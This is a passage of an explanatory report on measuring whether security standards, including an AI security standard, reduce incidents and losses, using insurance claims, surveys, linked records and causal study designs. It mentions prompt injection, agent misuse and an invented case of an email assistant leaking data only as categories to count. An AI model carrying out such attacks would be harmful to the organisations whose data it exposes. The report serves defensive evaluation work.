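Claims also leave out many organisations. In the UK government's latest breaches survey, 47 percent of businesses reported some cyber insurance, only 10 percent had a dedicated policy, and 22 percent did not know whether they were insured. Some organisations told interviewers that insurance was much cheaper with a Cyber Essentials certificate, so certified firms are probably overrepresented among the insured. Insurers also record what they owe the policyholder, not what its customers lost.

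### AI losses in insurers' figures

The insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) found "no incurred losses from AI-specific attack vectors", such as prompt injection, model exploitation and misuse of agents, in the first half of 2026. It traces 85.3 percent of losses to people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request. That share was 17.7 percent two years earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). These percentages do not show how much fraud losses grew, because the share would also rise if other losses fell.

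Resilience's result is a useful check on alarming forecasts, but it is weak evidence that such attacks cause no harm. Suppose an insurer has 200 clients whose agents face the 2 percent yearly risk in the invented example, and clients notice a quarter of their incidents. In six months, the insurer would hear of 0.5 incidents on average and would have about a 61 percent chance of hearing of none. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many policyholders run AI agents as well as how many made claims.

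Insurers may also have paid for attacks on AI without recognising them. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports a limited number of clearly confirmed AI-related losses, but also a large "grey area" in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove. An insurer could easily record the email assistant's leak as an ordinary data breach.

Other figures seem higher because they count something broader. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. "AI-related" could include a chatbot's mistakes, which were among the respondents' main concerns. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that chatbots featured in 5 percent of the web privacy claims that Coalition analysed. These were legal disputes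 over whether chatbot providers had intercepted conversations without consent, not attacks on AI systems.

Changes in policy wording could distort the figures further. Just over half of the clients with AI-related losses in the Business Insurance survey were fully covered, and some respondents said existing wording dated from a "pre-AI world". According to the survey report, a general move to new wording was unlikely without a surge in AI claims or lawsuits. If insurers started to exclude AI losses, claims would fall even though firms were still losing money. An evaluator should therefore record each year what each panel member's policy covers, and ask about refused claims as well as paid ones.

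### Surveys

Surveys can include firms that have no insurance and never report incidents, but their value depends on how the researchers choose respondents.

The UK breaches survey uses a random probability sample. Between August and December 2025, researchers questioned 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the UK's business population. The results therefore support estimates, with a margin of error, for all UK businesses within the survey's scope, which excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT.

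This edition was the first with a section on AI. It found that 21 percent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4 percent were adopting them and 6 percent were actively considering it. Among these three groups together, about 24 percent had security practices to manage the risks, 38 percent planned to have them within a year and 31 percent had no plans to. Because some of these firms had not adopted AI yet, the share of AI users with such practices may be different.

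These questions cover use and safeguards, not attacks on the AI tools. Adding a question about attacks would produce little data because only about 440 of the 2,112 businesses would use AI. Even if all of them ran agents with a 2 percent yearly risk of an incident, they would have about nine a year and notice about two.

IBM's study finds more incidents because every organisation in it has had a breach. The Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 602 organisations for the study about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) states that more than 20 percent reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Emerging Europe gives the figure as 21 percent, up from 13 percent a year earlier. It also reports an average cost of $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

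These numbers can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is, because the study includes only organisations that had one. The sample is also not random, and IBM states in its 2025 report that margins of error do not apply, that it did not test whether organisations that declined to take part were different, and that the sample probably favours those with more mature security programmes. Different organisations take part each year, so the rise from 13 to 21 percent may be partly due to the change in participants. The costs are estimates by people at the breached firms and include the projected value of lost customers.

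The average cost for prompt injection also comes from few cases, so a few expensive ones could change it considerably. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI incident. The two most common types each made up 27 percent of these incidents, or about 34, so prompt injection probably accounts for fewer than 34.

IBM's figures on access controls are even easier to misuse. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper AI access controls, while 40 percent of the whole sample had applied access controls to AI. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 4 percent of organisations with the controls had an AI breach, compared with 32 percent of those without. This gap is weaker evidence for access controls than it looks, because the two figures may use different definitions, and people whose AI system has just been breached are unlikely to describe its controls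 as proper.

The difference between IBM's 126 incidents and Resilience's zero losses is smaller than it looks. The most common causes in IBM's study were compromised plug-ins and other connected software, and badly configured cloud services. An insurer may classify both as ordinary hacking. The two sources also cover different organisations and mostly different months.

IBM also reports an average cost of about $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches, but these mostly involve deepfakes and malware, which a standard for protecting AI systems would not prevent. The headline of Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives this figure as the average for all breaches.

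### Company filings and police complaints

US-listed companies seldom give the cost of an incident when they report it. The Atlantic Council found that only seven of the nearly 200 incident reports available in March 2025 contained an estimate. A company can also report the cost under a different heading from the one for cyber incidents, as Delta Air Lines did with its loss of at least $500 million from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update. Filings are most useful for finding the largest cases and following their costs over time.

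The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims, many of them individuals. It put US losses for 2022 at $10.3 billion, while the International Monetary Fund put reported losses worldwide at about $5 billion. The US total is larger than the worldwide one, so the two must cover different things. Neither would show whether adopters of a standard lost less than non-adopters.

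### Why one case can change the average tenfold

Losses from cyber incidents are heavy-tailed, with most incidents costing little and a few costing so much that they dominate the total. In the UK survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. The previous edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology department, gave an average of £1,600, or £3,550 without the businesses that reported no cost. These averages imply that about 55 percent of the businesses reported no cost, so the average was far above the typical cost. The government also warns that a survey of this size can't reliably measure rare, very expensive cases.

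In the invented example, suppose instead that nearly every incident costs $10,000, but one adopter loses $1.81 million.

| Group | Incidents | Median loss | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters | 40 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Adopters, without the large case | 19 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Adopters, with the large case | 20 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

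The single case raises the adopters' average tenfold and makes their total five times that of the non-adopters, even though adopters had half as many incidents. If each incident in either group has a 2 percent chance of being this large, chance alone would give adopters at least one such case and non-adopters none in about 15 percent of years.

Data on much larger losses have the same problem. The Atlantic Council describes a list of 25 cyber catastrophes with an average cost of $14.8 billion. The list leaves out SolarWinds, though one estimate put its response costs alone at $100 billion. Adding that amount would raise the average to about $18 billion.

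An evaluator should report the frequency and severity of losses separately. For severity, the median and the 95th percentile are more stable than the average, and the evaluator should report the total both with and without the largest case. Giving losses as a share of revenue also helps, because a loss that a bank could absorb might close a small firm.

The median would stay the same if a standard prevented every ruinous theft and none of the small ones. The report should therefore also count losses above a fixed amount, such as $1 million, and describe the largest cases individually, naming those that are public. Each description should explain how the attacker got in and whether the standard had a control that should have stopped the attack. If the $1.81 million theft happened through a system outside the standard's scope, it is weak evidence against the standard. If the attacker got past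 a control that an assessor had certified as working, that failure may be the most important finding in the study.

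## Join the sources and estimate the effect

After a theft through an AI agent, the insurer may know the cost, and the certification body may know that the victim followed the standard. Only the victim's logs show which control failed. An evaluator has to join these records for each organisation before comparing adopters with non-adopters. Even then, some incidents will be missing from every source, usually more from one group than the other.

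### Match the records

Record linkage is the statistical term for joining records from different sources. It works best when every source uses the same identifier for the same thing.

| What to match | Identifier | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Company registration number | A subsidiary holds the certificate while its parent holds the insurance |
| AI system | Product name, version and file hash | The customer of a rented model often can't get the hash |
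| Vulnerability | CVE identifier | Most prompt injections have none |
| Incident | A number assigned at the first report | Databases don't pass such numbers on to each other |

The organisation's registration number is the most important field for joining the sources. Certificates, claims and incident reports may carry only a name, and "Smith Ltd" in one file may be "Smith Group" in the next. The evaluator should ask each source to add the number when it creates a record, because looking it up years later is slow and produces mistakes. For the public bodies and foreign firms that have no such number, software can compare names, addresses and web domains, and a person can check the doubtful pairs.

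The study described so far counts each organisation at most once a year, so for its main result, records need to match only on organisation and year. To add up losses, the evaluator must also match individual incidents, which is harder. An incident can be counted twice if one database gives the date of the theft and another the date of its discovery, and two thefts from the same firm in the same week can be mistaken for one.

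Failing to match adopters to their certificates usually makes a standard look less effective than it is. Suppose half of the 2,000 adopters in the invented example hold their certificates under a parent company's number, so the evaluator counts them as non-adopters. The non-adopter group then has 3,000 organisations and 50 incidents, 40 from true non-adopters and 10 from misclassified adopters. The group's risk appears to be 1.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and the standard appears to cut risk by 40 percent instead of 50 percent. Checking a random sample of 200 organisations by hand would show how common the mistake is.

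### Keep the names away from the incidents

Firms will be reluctant to take part if their insurer could learn about an incident they never claimed for, or a regulator about one they never reported. A procedure with separate roles can prevent this:

1. The certification body, the insurers and the incident database agree on a secret key.
2. Each of them uses the key to turn every registration number into a code, and removes the names. The same number always produces the same code.
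3. They send the coded records, with only the fields the study needs, to a trusted body that does not have the key.
4. The trusted body matches the codes, replaces them with random numbers and lets the evaluator analyse the joined data on its own computers.
5. It checks every result for identifying details before the evaluator takes it away.

The sources need the secret key because a public register contains only a few million company numbers. If they used an ordinary hash, anyone could hash every number on the register and match the results to the codes to identify each firm. Sources also have to correct typing errors before they make the codes, since one wrong digit produces a completely different code.

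Even with codes in place of names, anyone who follows the news might recognise a bank that lost $1.81 million in March. The sources can send the quarter instead of the date and a range instead of the exact loss, and the trusted body can refuse to release any figure that covers fewer than, say, five organisations. It also has to make sure nobody can work out a withheld figure by subtracting the published ones from the total. The text of prompts and emails should never enter the joined data.

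The Atlantic Council wants one federal body to collect, analyse and publish data on cyber harm from all sectors, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures unemployment. A single body could apply the same definitions to every record. But firms may withhold data from a body that can also fine them, and attackers would have reason to steal a complete record of successful attacks. A statistics office would be better suited to the job than a security regulator, because it can't punish firms and is used to handling confidential business records.

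### Correct for what each group reports

Suppose the sources are linked perfectly. Adopters and non-adopters each have 40 incidents in the year before the standard, and a quarter of each group's incidents reach the joined data. The standard then halves the adopters' incidents. Because it also requires logging, 60 percent of the remaining incidents are now detected and reach the data, so the adopters' recorded incidents rise from 10 to 12.

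| Group and year | Real incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters, year before | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Adopters, year before | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Non-adopters, year after | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Adopters, year after | 20 | 60% | 12 |

As in the earlier examples, the raw counts for the year after, 12 against 10, make the standard look harmful.

The usual remedy is to compare each group with its own past, a method called difference-in-differences. The evaluator subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters:

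(12 − 10) − (10 − 10) = +2

This removes permanent differences between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a change in the threat level. It fails here because the reporting rate changed in only one group, in the year the standard took effect. The standard still appears to cause two extra incidents.

As before, the evaluator has to divide each count by its own reporting rate. The non-adopters' total is 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 and the adopters' is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. In the year before, both totals were 40, so the corrected calculation is

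(20 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −20

and the standard prevents 20 incidents. The evaluator needs a reporting rate for each group in each year, from the planted attacks and confidential incident lists described earlier.

The corrected numbers are right on average but uncertain. If the evaluator estimates each reporting rate from 200 test cases, the best estimate is that adopters have half the risk of non-adopters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.2 times the risk. The standard could therefore have prevented four-fifths of incidents or made them a fifth more common. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from having only 10 and 12 reports. Five years of similar data would narrow the interval to about 0.3 to 0.8, enough to rule out the possibility that the standard had no effect.

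An evaluator who can't measure reporting rates well can still calculate the adopters' reporting rate at which the standard would have had no effect. If non-adopters report a quarter of their incidents, their 10 reports mean they had 40. Adopters' 12 reports would also mean 40 incidents if they reported 30 percent of theirs. The standard therefore reduced incidents if adopters report more than 30 percent, and even a rough test can often show whether they do.

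### Estimate the incidents missing from both lists

Two incomplete lists can show roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has tags. Take a separate invented group of organisations, for which an incident database has 10 incidents in a year, insurers have 12, and 3 are on both lists. The database contains 3 of the insurers' 12, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all the incidents, the total is about 40. In general,

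N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Here N = 10 × 12 ÷ 3 = 40. The two lists contain 19 different incidents between them, so about 21 are on neither.

With so few incidents, a single linkage mistake can change the estimate considerably. One more match would lower it to 30, and one fewer would raise it to 60.

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. That is often false. Suppose there are 20 large incidents and 20 small ones. Victims report 45 percent of the large incidents to the database and file insurance claims for 55 percent, but both rates are only 5 percent for the small ones. The database will have 10 incidents and the insurers 12, with about 5 on both lists. The formula then gives 10 × 12 ÷ 5 = 24 incidents instead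 of 40.

Lists can also overlap too little. If lawyers advise firms that have made a claim not to report the incident to anyone else, perhaps only 1 incident will be on both lists, and the estimate will be 120. Uninsured firms, which can't appear on the insurers' list, bias the result only if they report to the database at a different rate from insured ones.

Estimating large and small incidents separately could remove the first error. But there would probably be only one report and one claim for small incidents, with no incident on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. A third list, such as customers' complaints, helps more because statisticians can use it to test whether the first two are independent.

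The two-source estimate covers only incidents that someone noticed. Adding more lists would not change this, because unnoticed incidents appear on none of them. If the organisations notice half of their incidents, an estimate of 40 implies a real total of about 80. The evaluator should apply the method to adopters and non-adopters separately and use it to check the reporting rates from planted attacks.

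### Choose a comparison

Correct totals for both groups don't prove that the standard caused the difference between them. The evaluator also needs a reason to believe that, without the standard, adopters would have had the same risk as non-adopters. Four study designs can provide that reason.

| Design | What the evaluator compares | Data needed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Organisations that a lottery picked and the rest | Consent before the start, then outcomes for everyone | Many of those picked don't adopt |
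| Staggered introduction | Places where a rule already applies and places where it doesn't yet | Exact start dates and several earlier periods of outcomes | Firms follow the rule everywhere once one place has it |
| Matched comparison | Adopters and similar non-adopters | Size, sector, AI use and past incidents from before adoption | The groups differ in ways that nobody recorded |
| Threshold | Organisations just above and just below a legal cut-off | Size before the rule's announcement, and many organisations near the cut-off | Firms stay small to avoid the rule |

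A randomised trial is the most reliable design because chance decides who adopts, so careful firms end up in both groups. Nobody can order firms at random to follow a voluntary standard, but a government could offer free help with adoption to some firms, chosen by lottery, and promise the others the same help two years later. The evaluator would then compare all the firms that received the offer, including those that turned it down, with all the firms that did not.

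Suppose the offer raises adoption from 10 to 50 percent, and adoption cuts the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. The risk will then be 1.5 percent among organisations with the offer and 1.9 percent among the others. Dividing this gap of 0.4 percentage points by 0.4, the extra share of organisations that adopted, gives the effect of adoption, a reduction of 1 percentage point. However, by the earlier formula, detecting the 0.4-point gap would take about 16,400 organisations in each group.

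A trial can also avoid the reporting problem. If the organisers pay for the same logging in both groups, both should notice a similar share of their incidents. The trial would then measure the effect of the standard's other controls, but not the benefit of logging.

A threshold study relies on a rule that applies only to organisations at or above a certain size. If a law made the standard compulsory for organisations with 250 or more staff, firms with 245 and 255 staff should otherwise be much alike, and a sudden drop in incidents at 250 would probably be due to the law. The evaluator would have to check that no other rule starts at the same size. Small numbers are again a problem. The UK had 10,895 organisations with 250 or more staff in 2023, according to business statistics cited by Pye Tait Consulting. Most of them probably have far more than 250 staff, and not all of them run AI agents.

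For EN 304 223, ETSI's AI security standard, the most practical design is a matched comparison within the panel described earlier, with a lottery for free help if a government will pay for it. The different dates on which national bodies published the standard do not amount to a staggered introduction, because a firm could follow ETSI's text whether or not its national body had published it.

The studies described below all examine whether ordinary cybersecurity measures work. None evaluates a security standard for AI systems.

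### Staggered laws on data breaches

US breach-notification laws require organisations that lose personal data to tell the people affected. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Legislators expected the laws to reduce identity theft, because people who knew about a breach could protect their accounts and firms would want to avoid the embarrassment of reporting one.

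Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used the different start dates to estimate the effect. Their data were identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 50 states in 16 half-year periods between 2002 and 2009. In simplified form, their main model was

log(complaints) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors + error

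where "law" is 1 in a state once its law is in force and 0 before. The state effect absorbs permanent differences between states, such as their size, and the period effect absorbs national changes. The other factors included income, unemployment and complaints about other kinds of fraud. What remains is β, the approximate proportional change in complaints after a law. Their estimate in a draft of the paper was a fall of 5.7 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The published version put it at 6.1 percent.

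The study's choice to count victims' complaints is worth copying. Counting breaches would have been simpler, but firms disclosed many breaches only because the laws made them, so the recorded number rose after the laws passed. The laws did not require victims to report anything. An evaluator of an AI standard could similarly count customers' complaints of stolen money or data, which depend less on a firm's logs than the firm's own incident reports do.

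A letter about a breach may prompt someone to check their account and complain, so the number of complaints can still change even if the amount of identity theft doesn't. Romanosky and colleagues tried to control for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers from each state, and the result held. But newspaper coverage is a weak substitute for data on the letters, which reached the people most likely to complain.

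They also tested whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have biased the comparison, and found no sign that they had. The time from a bill's introduction to the law taking effect ranged from about 2 to 30 months, for reasons that often had little to do with crime. Firms that volunteer for a standard choose when to adopt it, perhaps just after an attack, so a study of them can't assume that the timing is unrelated to attacks.

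The size of the estimate is harder to accept, because the model covered all identity theft complaints and much identity theft has nothing to do with company breaches. In one study of criminal cases that the paper cites, 26.5 percent of the cases with a known source began with a firm. If that share held generally, a 5.7 percent fall in all complaints would mean the laws prevented more than a fifth of identity theft from firms. Yet after a breach at the data company ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Better security at firms could account for the rest of the fall, but the paper did not measure it.

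The result also depended on the analysis. When the outcome was complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total, the estimated fall was about 4.1 percent, with weaker evidence. *Recommended* (Dissent, 2010), on a website about data breaches, shares a post in which Romanosky says the team's first analysis found no effect and the fall of about 6 percent appeared with data up to 2009.

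Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, returned to the question with about 20 years of FTC data and a different method, synthetic control. For each state with a new law, Kesari built a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rate had closely followed that state's before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after the law. A basic notification law reduced complaints by about 5.6 percent, close to the earlier estimate. Laws that also required firms to notify the state's attorney general reduced them by 9.6 percent, and laws that covered encrypted data when thieves could also decrypt it reduced them by 11.5 percent.

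Complaints rose by 4.9 percent where firms had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk, so this provision seemed to do harm. The extra notification letters may have led to more complaints without any more theft, just as logging did in the invented example. Kesari finds little evidence for this explanation, but nobody can rule it out without a measured reporting rate.

Missing baseline data also limited which laws the study could evaluate. The method needs a long record from before each law, so Kesari left out any state with fewer than five earlier periods of data. This excluded California's 2003 law, which was the first and became the model for many others.

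Other studies of the same laws reached different conclusions. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) used an ordinary regression and data up to 2015. According to Kesari, it found opposite effects for three provisions: deadlines, encryption rules and exemptions for low-risk breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches or in later misuse of the data. But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, which also applied difference-in-differences to the staggered laws, reports a significant reduction in breaches at individual firms.

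The laws could make firms disclose more of their breaches while reducing the real number, which could explain some of the conflicting findings. Firms that operate nationally may also have followed the first strict laws everywhere, which would make later laws look ineffective. Researchers still disagree about these laws, even though the laws apply to whole states, have known start dates and have been in force for up to two decades. A voluntary AI standard with a few hundred adopters and two years of data will be harder to evaluate.

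### Comparisons of firms with and without a control

Studies of single controls are more common than studies of whole standards. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 such studies, all of which linked the controls of real organisations to incidents or losses. Eleven came from industry, and none was a randomised trial. Because the studies measured different things, the review compared how controls ranked within each study rather than the size of their effects.

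Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, consistently ranked first among security measures, and quick patching ranked second. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded functions, were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim.

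Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, shows why such rankings need care. Microsoft's researchers found that it cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99 percent. In Marsh's study of whole organisations, it had the weakest effect of 11 controls, at 1.44 times. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms roll it out unevenly, leaving some accounts without it, and that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. An AI control could have the same gap. For example, a limit on which accounts an email assistant can open may work in the assistant a tester examines but be missing from one the sales team set up.

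They conclude that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one. An evaluator should therefore record the share of systems that a control covers and the number of days it worked, as a medical trial records the dose. A yes-or-no questionnaire would group a firm that protects one agent out of ten with a firm that protects all ten.

Most of the studies compared firms that had a control with firms that didn't and made little or no adjustment for other differences. Suppose a standard has no effect, and the yearly risk is 4 percent for large firms and 1 percent for small ones. If three-quarters of adopters are large, compared with a quarter of non-adopters, the adopters' risk will be 3.25 percent and the non-adopters' 1.75 percent, so the standard will appear to nearly double the risk. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships of this kind produce spurious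 results. In this example, comparing firms of the same size would correct the error.

In one study of web hosting companies that Woods and Seymour describe, a company's size, measured by the number of addresses and domains it managed, explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3 percent.

Other differences are harder to adjust for because nobody records them. In a study of ransomware victims, 69 percent of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a firm restore its files, so it is more likely that the firms using it were better run in general and had also prepared for recovery. A matched comparison for an AI security standard should include an outcome that the standard could not have influenced, such as laptop theft. If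 adopters do better on that outcome too, some of their advantage on other outcomes probably has nothing to do with the standard.

The evidence is also skewed towards controls that outsiders can observe. Researchers can scan a firm's public servers without permission, so they know much more about patching than about access limits inside the firm. This problem will be worse for AI agents, because most of the relevant controls are internal.

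Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Microsoft was studying its own product, and the review was written by two people affiliated with Coalition, one of the insurers whose figures it uses. They reply, fairly, that the controls at the top of their ranking are mostly routine maintenance rather than products someone could sell. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which controls to test first, but the multipliers in the individual studies probably reflect both the effect of the control and the kind of firm that has it.

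### The Cyber Essentials claims figure

Of the standards in these studies, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme comes with the boldest claim. Ministers have cited the 92 percent difference in insurance claims, mentioned earlier, as proof that the scheme works, and a 2026 UK government press release still described the figure as "proving it works".

The NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. An earlier version, based on claims in 2022, was 80 percent. According to Pye Tait Consulting, that version compared certified organisations with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate.

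Comparing insured certified firms with insured uncertified firms is better than comparing certified firms with all others. Only organisations with a turnover below £20 million can have the free policy, so differences in size between certified and uncertified firms may matter less here than across the whole economy. But the free policy comes with the certificate, so uncertified firms must have got their cover another way, perhaps by buying it. Firms that pay for cover may be the ones that expect to need it, and they are also more likely to remember that they have it.

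The terms of the free policy could also lower the number of claims. It covers losses only up to £25,000, and some certified firms told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had more cover elsewhere. After a serious attack, such a firm would probably claim on its larger policy, so the free policy's provider would not record a claim.

A 92 percent reduction would also be surprisingly large. In Marsh's study, the strongest single control was associated with about 82 percent fewer claims, and that comparison probably overstated the control's effect. Cyber Essentials includes several of the highly ranked controls, so a real benefit is plausible, but the claims figure isn't enough to tell how large it is.

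Testing the controls on paper gave a result similar to that of the 2015 evaluation mentioned earlier. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which researchers invented four company networks and drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random, of which 137 could have affected the networks. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 percent of those 137. The researchers assumed that the companies installed patches on time, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random, so the share in practice is probably well below that.

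The minister who announced the 92 percent figure also said that organisations that require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials are known to have fewer incidents through those suppliers. A UK government evaluation published the same day offers little support for this. Of 315 certificate holders whom Pye Tait Consulting asked, 8 percent had noticed a reduction in such incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, 35 percent had not, and 57 percent found it too difficult to say.

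Interviewing more firms would not fix this. Pye Tait Consulting telephoned 8,845 organisations to find a comparison group that had never held a certificate, and obtained 491 interviews, a response rate of 6 percent. Some organisations refused because they did not want to discuss their security with an outsider, so the group may leave out the firms with the most to hide.

Joining the list of certificates to insurers' records would avoid that problem, because firms would not have to answer any questions. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the number of eligible organisations at more than 5 million, so there are plenty of uncertified firms to match with the certified ones. Insurers would need to provide the number of policies and claims in each group by firm size and sector, including claims on any other policy a firm held. The most useful data would be certified firms' claims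 from the years before they were certified, which would provide the missing baseline.

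## Judge an evaluation made without the data

Most published evaluations use one or two of the sources described so far, so readers have to judge how much those can support. The table lists four common claims about a standard, the data each one needs, and the weaker claim an evaluation can support without that data.

| Claim | Data needed | Weaker claim that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "The standard is widely adopted" | Current certificates or declarations for each organisation, and the number of organisations that could adopt | A certain number of certificates exist |
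| "It covers current attacks" | The standard's text, a dated list of attacks in real use, and each attack's share of the total | The text has provisions against the attacks that the reviewers listed |
| "It stops them" | Repeated tests on live systems, logs of blocked and successful attacks, and the same records from similar non-adopters | The controls blocked these test attacks on the day of the test |
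| "It reduces harm" | Incidents and losses of adopters and similar non-adopters, before and after, with each group's reporting rate | Adopters recorded fewer incidents or smaller losses than others did |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, every firm in a country might follow a standard that covers only old attacks. A quick check is to read the methods first, decide which row the data can support, and then see whether the summary makes a claim from a lower row. It also helps to ask what the result would have been if the standard had done nothing. The number of certificates, for instance, would be the same.

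People often drop the warnings attached to a figure when they repeat it. The Atlantic Council quotes researchers who published a table of cybercrime costs in 2012 and warned readers not to add up its figures. Journalists did so anyway, and their headline figures for global cybercrime were essentially 20 times the researchers' estimate of UK income tax evasion, the largest number in the table.

### Audits of a standard's text

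*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023; a risk toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Its abstract reports that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". This is a share of identified risks, but a reader could easily take it for the share of attacks that would get past an organisation that followed NIST's advice.

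The number measures something else. Five researchers read each document line by line and noted every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. One example is NIST's phrase "acceptable limits", which the framework does not define. The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and used the two ratings to sort the concerns into four levels of risk. They then calculated

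gap = (high-risk + extremely high-risk concerns) ÷ all concerns

The 69 percent figure is the share of the researchers' own 78 complaints about NIST's text that they considered serious. The calculation uses no data on attacks, incidents or organisations. A framework with a single flaw would score 100 percent if that flaw was serious. One with 50 serious flaws and 50 trivial ones would score 50 percent, and adding another 50 trivial flaws would lower its score to 33 percent.

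The paper's figures also conflict. It reports NIST's gap as 69 percent in the abstract and 56 percent in the discussion. Its section on NIST counts 19 extremely high and 30 high risks among the 78 concerns, a share of 63 percent. The same calculation from the paper's counts gives 61 percent for ALTAI, where it reports 75, and 63 percent for the ICO's toolkit, where it reports 80. The three documents then score almost the same, so the paper's ranking of them largely disappears.

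The list of concerns is more reliable than the percentages. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a measure where 0.8 indicates high reliability. Four industry experts also reviewed the findings, though only a subset and for about an hour each, and the researchers dropped any concern that fewer than three of them accepted. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed flawless implementation, may have missed some concerns, and relied on subjective ratings of risk. They also note that the ICO's toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards.

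Its real-world examples don't show whether following NIST's framework reduces harm. To illustrate weaknesses in the framework, it describes a 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. NIST published the framework in January 2023, so neither company could have been following it.

An audit like this is useful to people writing the standard's next version, who could start by defining "acceptable limits". It can also help an evaluator choose which provisions to test, since firms may have interpreted a vague one in very different ways. The audit supports a claim about what the standard covers, but an audit of this kind, even a clean one, is weak evidence of whether a standard works.

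### The password rule

An auditor would probably have found little wrong with NIST's old advice on passwords. The rule, to mix capitals, numbers and symbols and change the password often, was precise and easy to check. According to the Atlantic Council, the reasoning was that complex passwords would force attackers to try every combination of characters, and frequent changes would make them start again. NIST wrote the advice for federal agencies and their contractors, and many other companies copied it.

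The arithmetic also supported the rule, but only for passwords chosen at random. A random eight-character password drawn from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard has about 6 quadrillion (94⁸) possibilities. If a user instead capitalises one of 10,000 common words and adds one of 100 familiar endings, an attacker who knows the habit needs at most a million guesses. Software that enforces the rule accepts both passwords.

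An evaluator could therefore have found that the rule was widely adopted and clearly written, and that the control ran as designed. Only data on break-ins would have revealed the problem. The council doesn't provide that data either. It cites a company's article about the change in NIST's advice and gives no count of compromised accounts. The case is good evidence that users and attackers adapted in ways that defeated the rule's purpose, but not of how many accounts were lost as a result.

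Some controls for AI agents could fail similarly. A standard might require a person to approve every action an agent takes on customer data. An employee who gets 300 requests a day may soon approve them without reading, while the log records that a human reviewed every action. An evaluator could test for this by planting a few obviously harmful requests among the real ones.

### The ransomware count

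Even with outcome data, which the password rule lacked, an evaluation needs a suitable comparison. Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024) reported 2.75 times as many ransomware attacks as a year earlier, while the US government and its allies were increasing their operations against ransomware gangs. The increase doesn't show that the operations failed, because Microsoft had no count of the attacks that would have happened without them.

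Some details changed as others repeated the figure. Cybersecurity Dive (2024) called it a 275 percent increase, which would be 3.75 times as many attacks. The Atlantic Council placed the rise in the final months of 2024, but the count ran from July 2023 to June 2024. The dates matter because US and UK authorities disrupted the LockBit gang in February 2024, more than halfway through the period counted.

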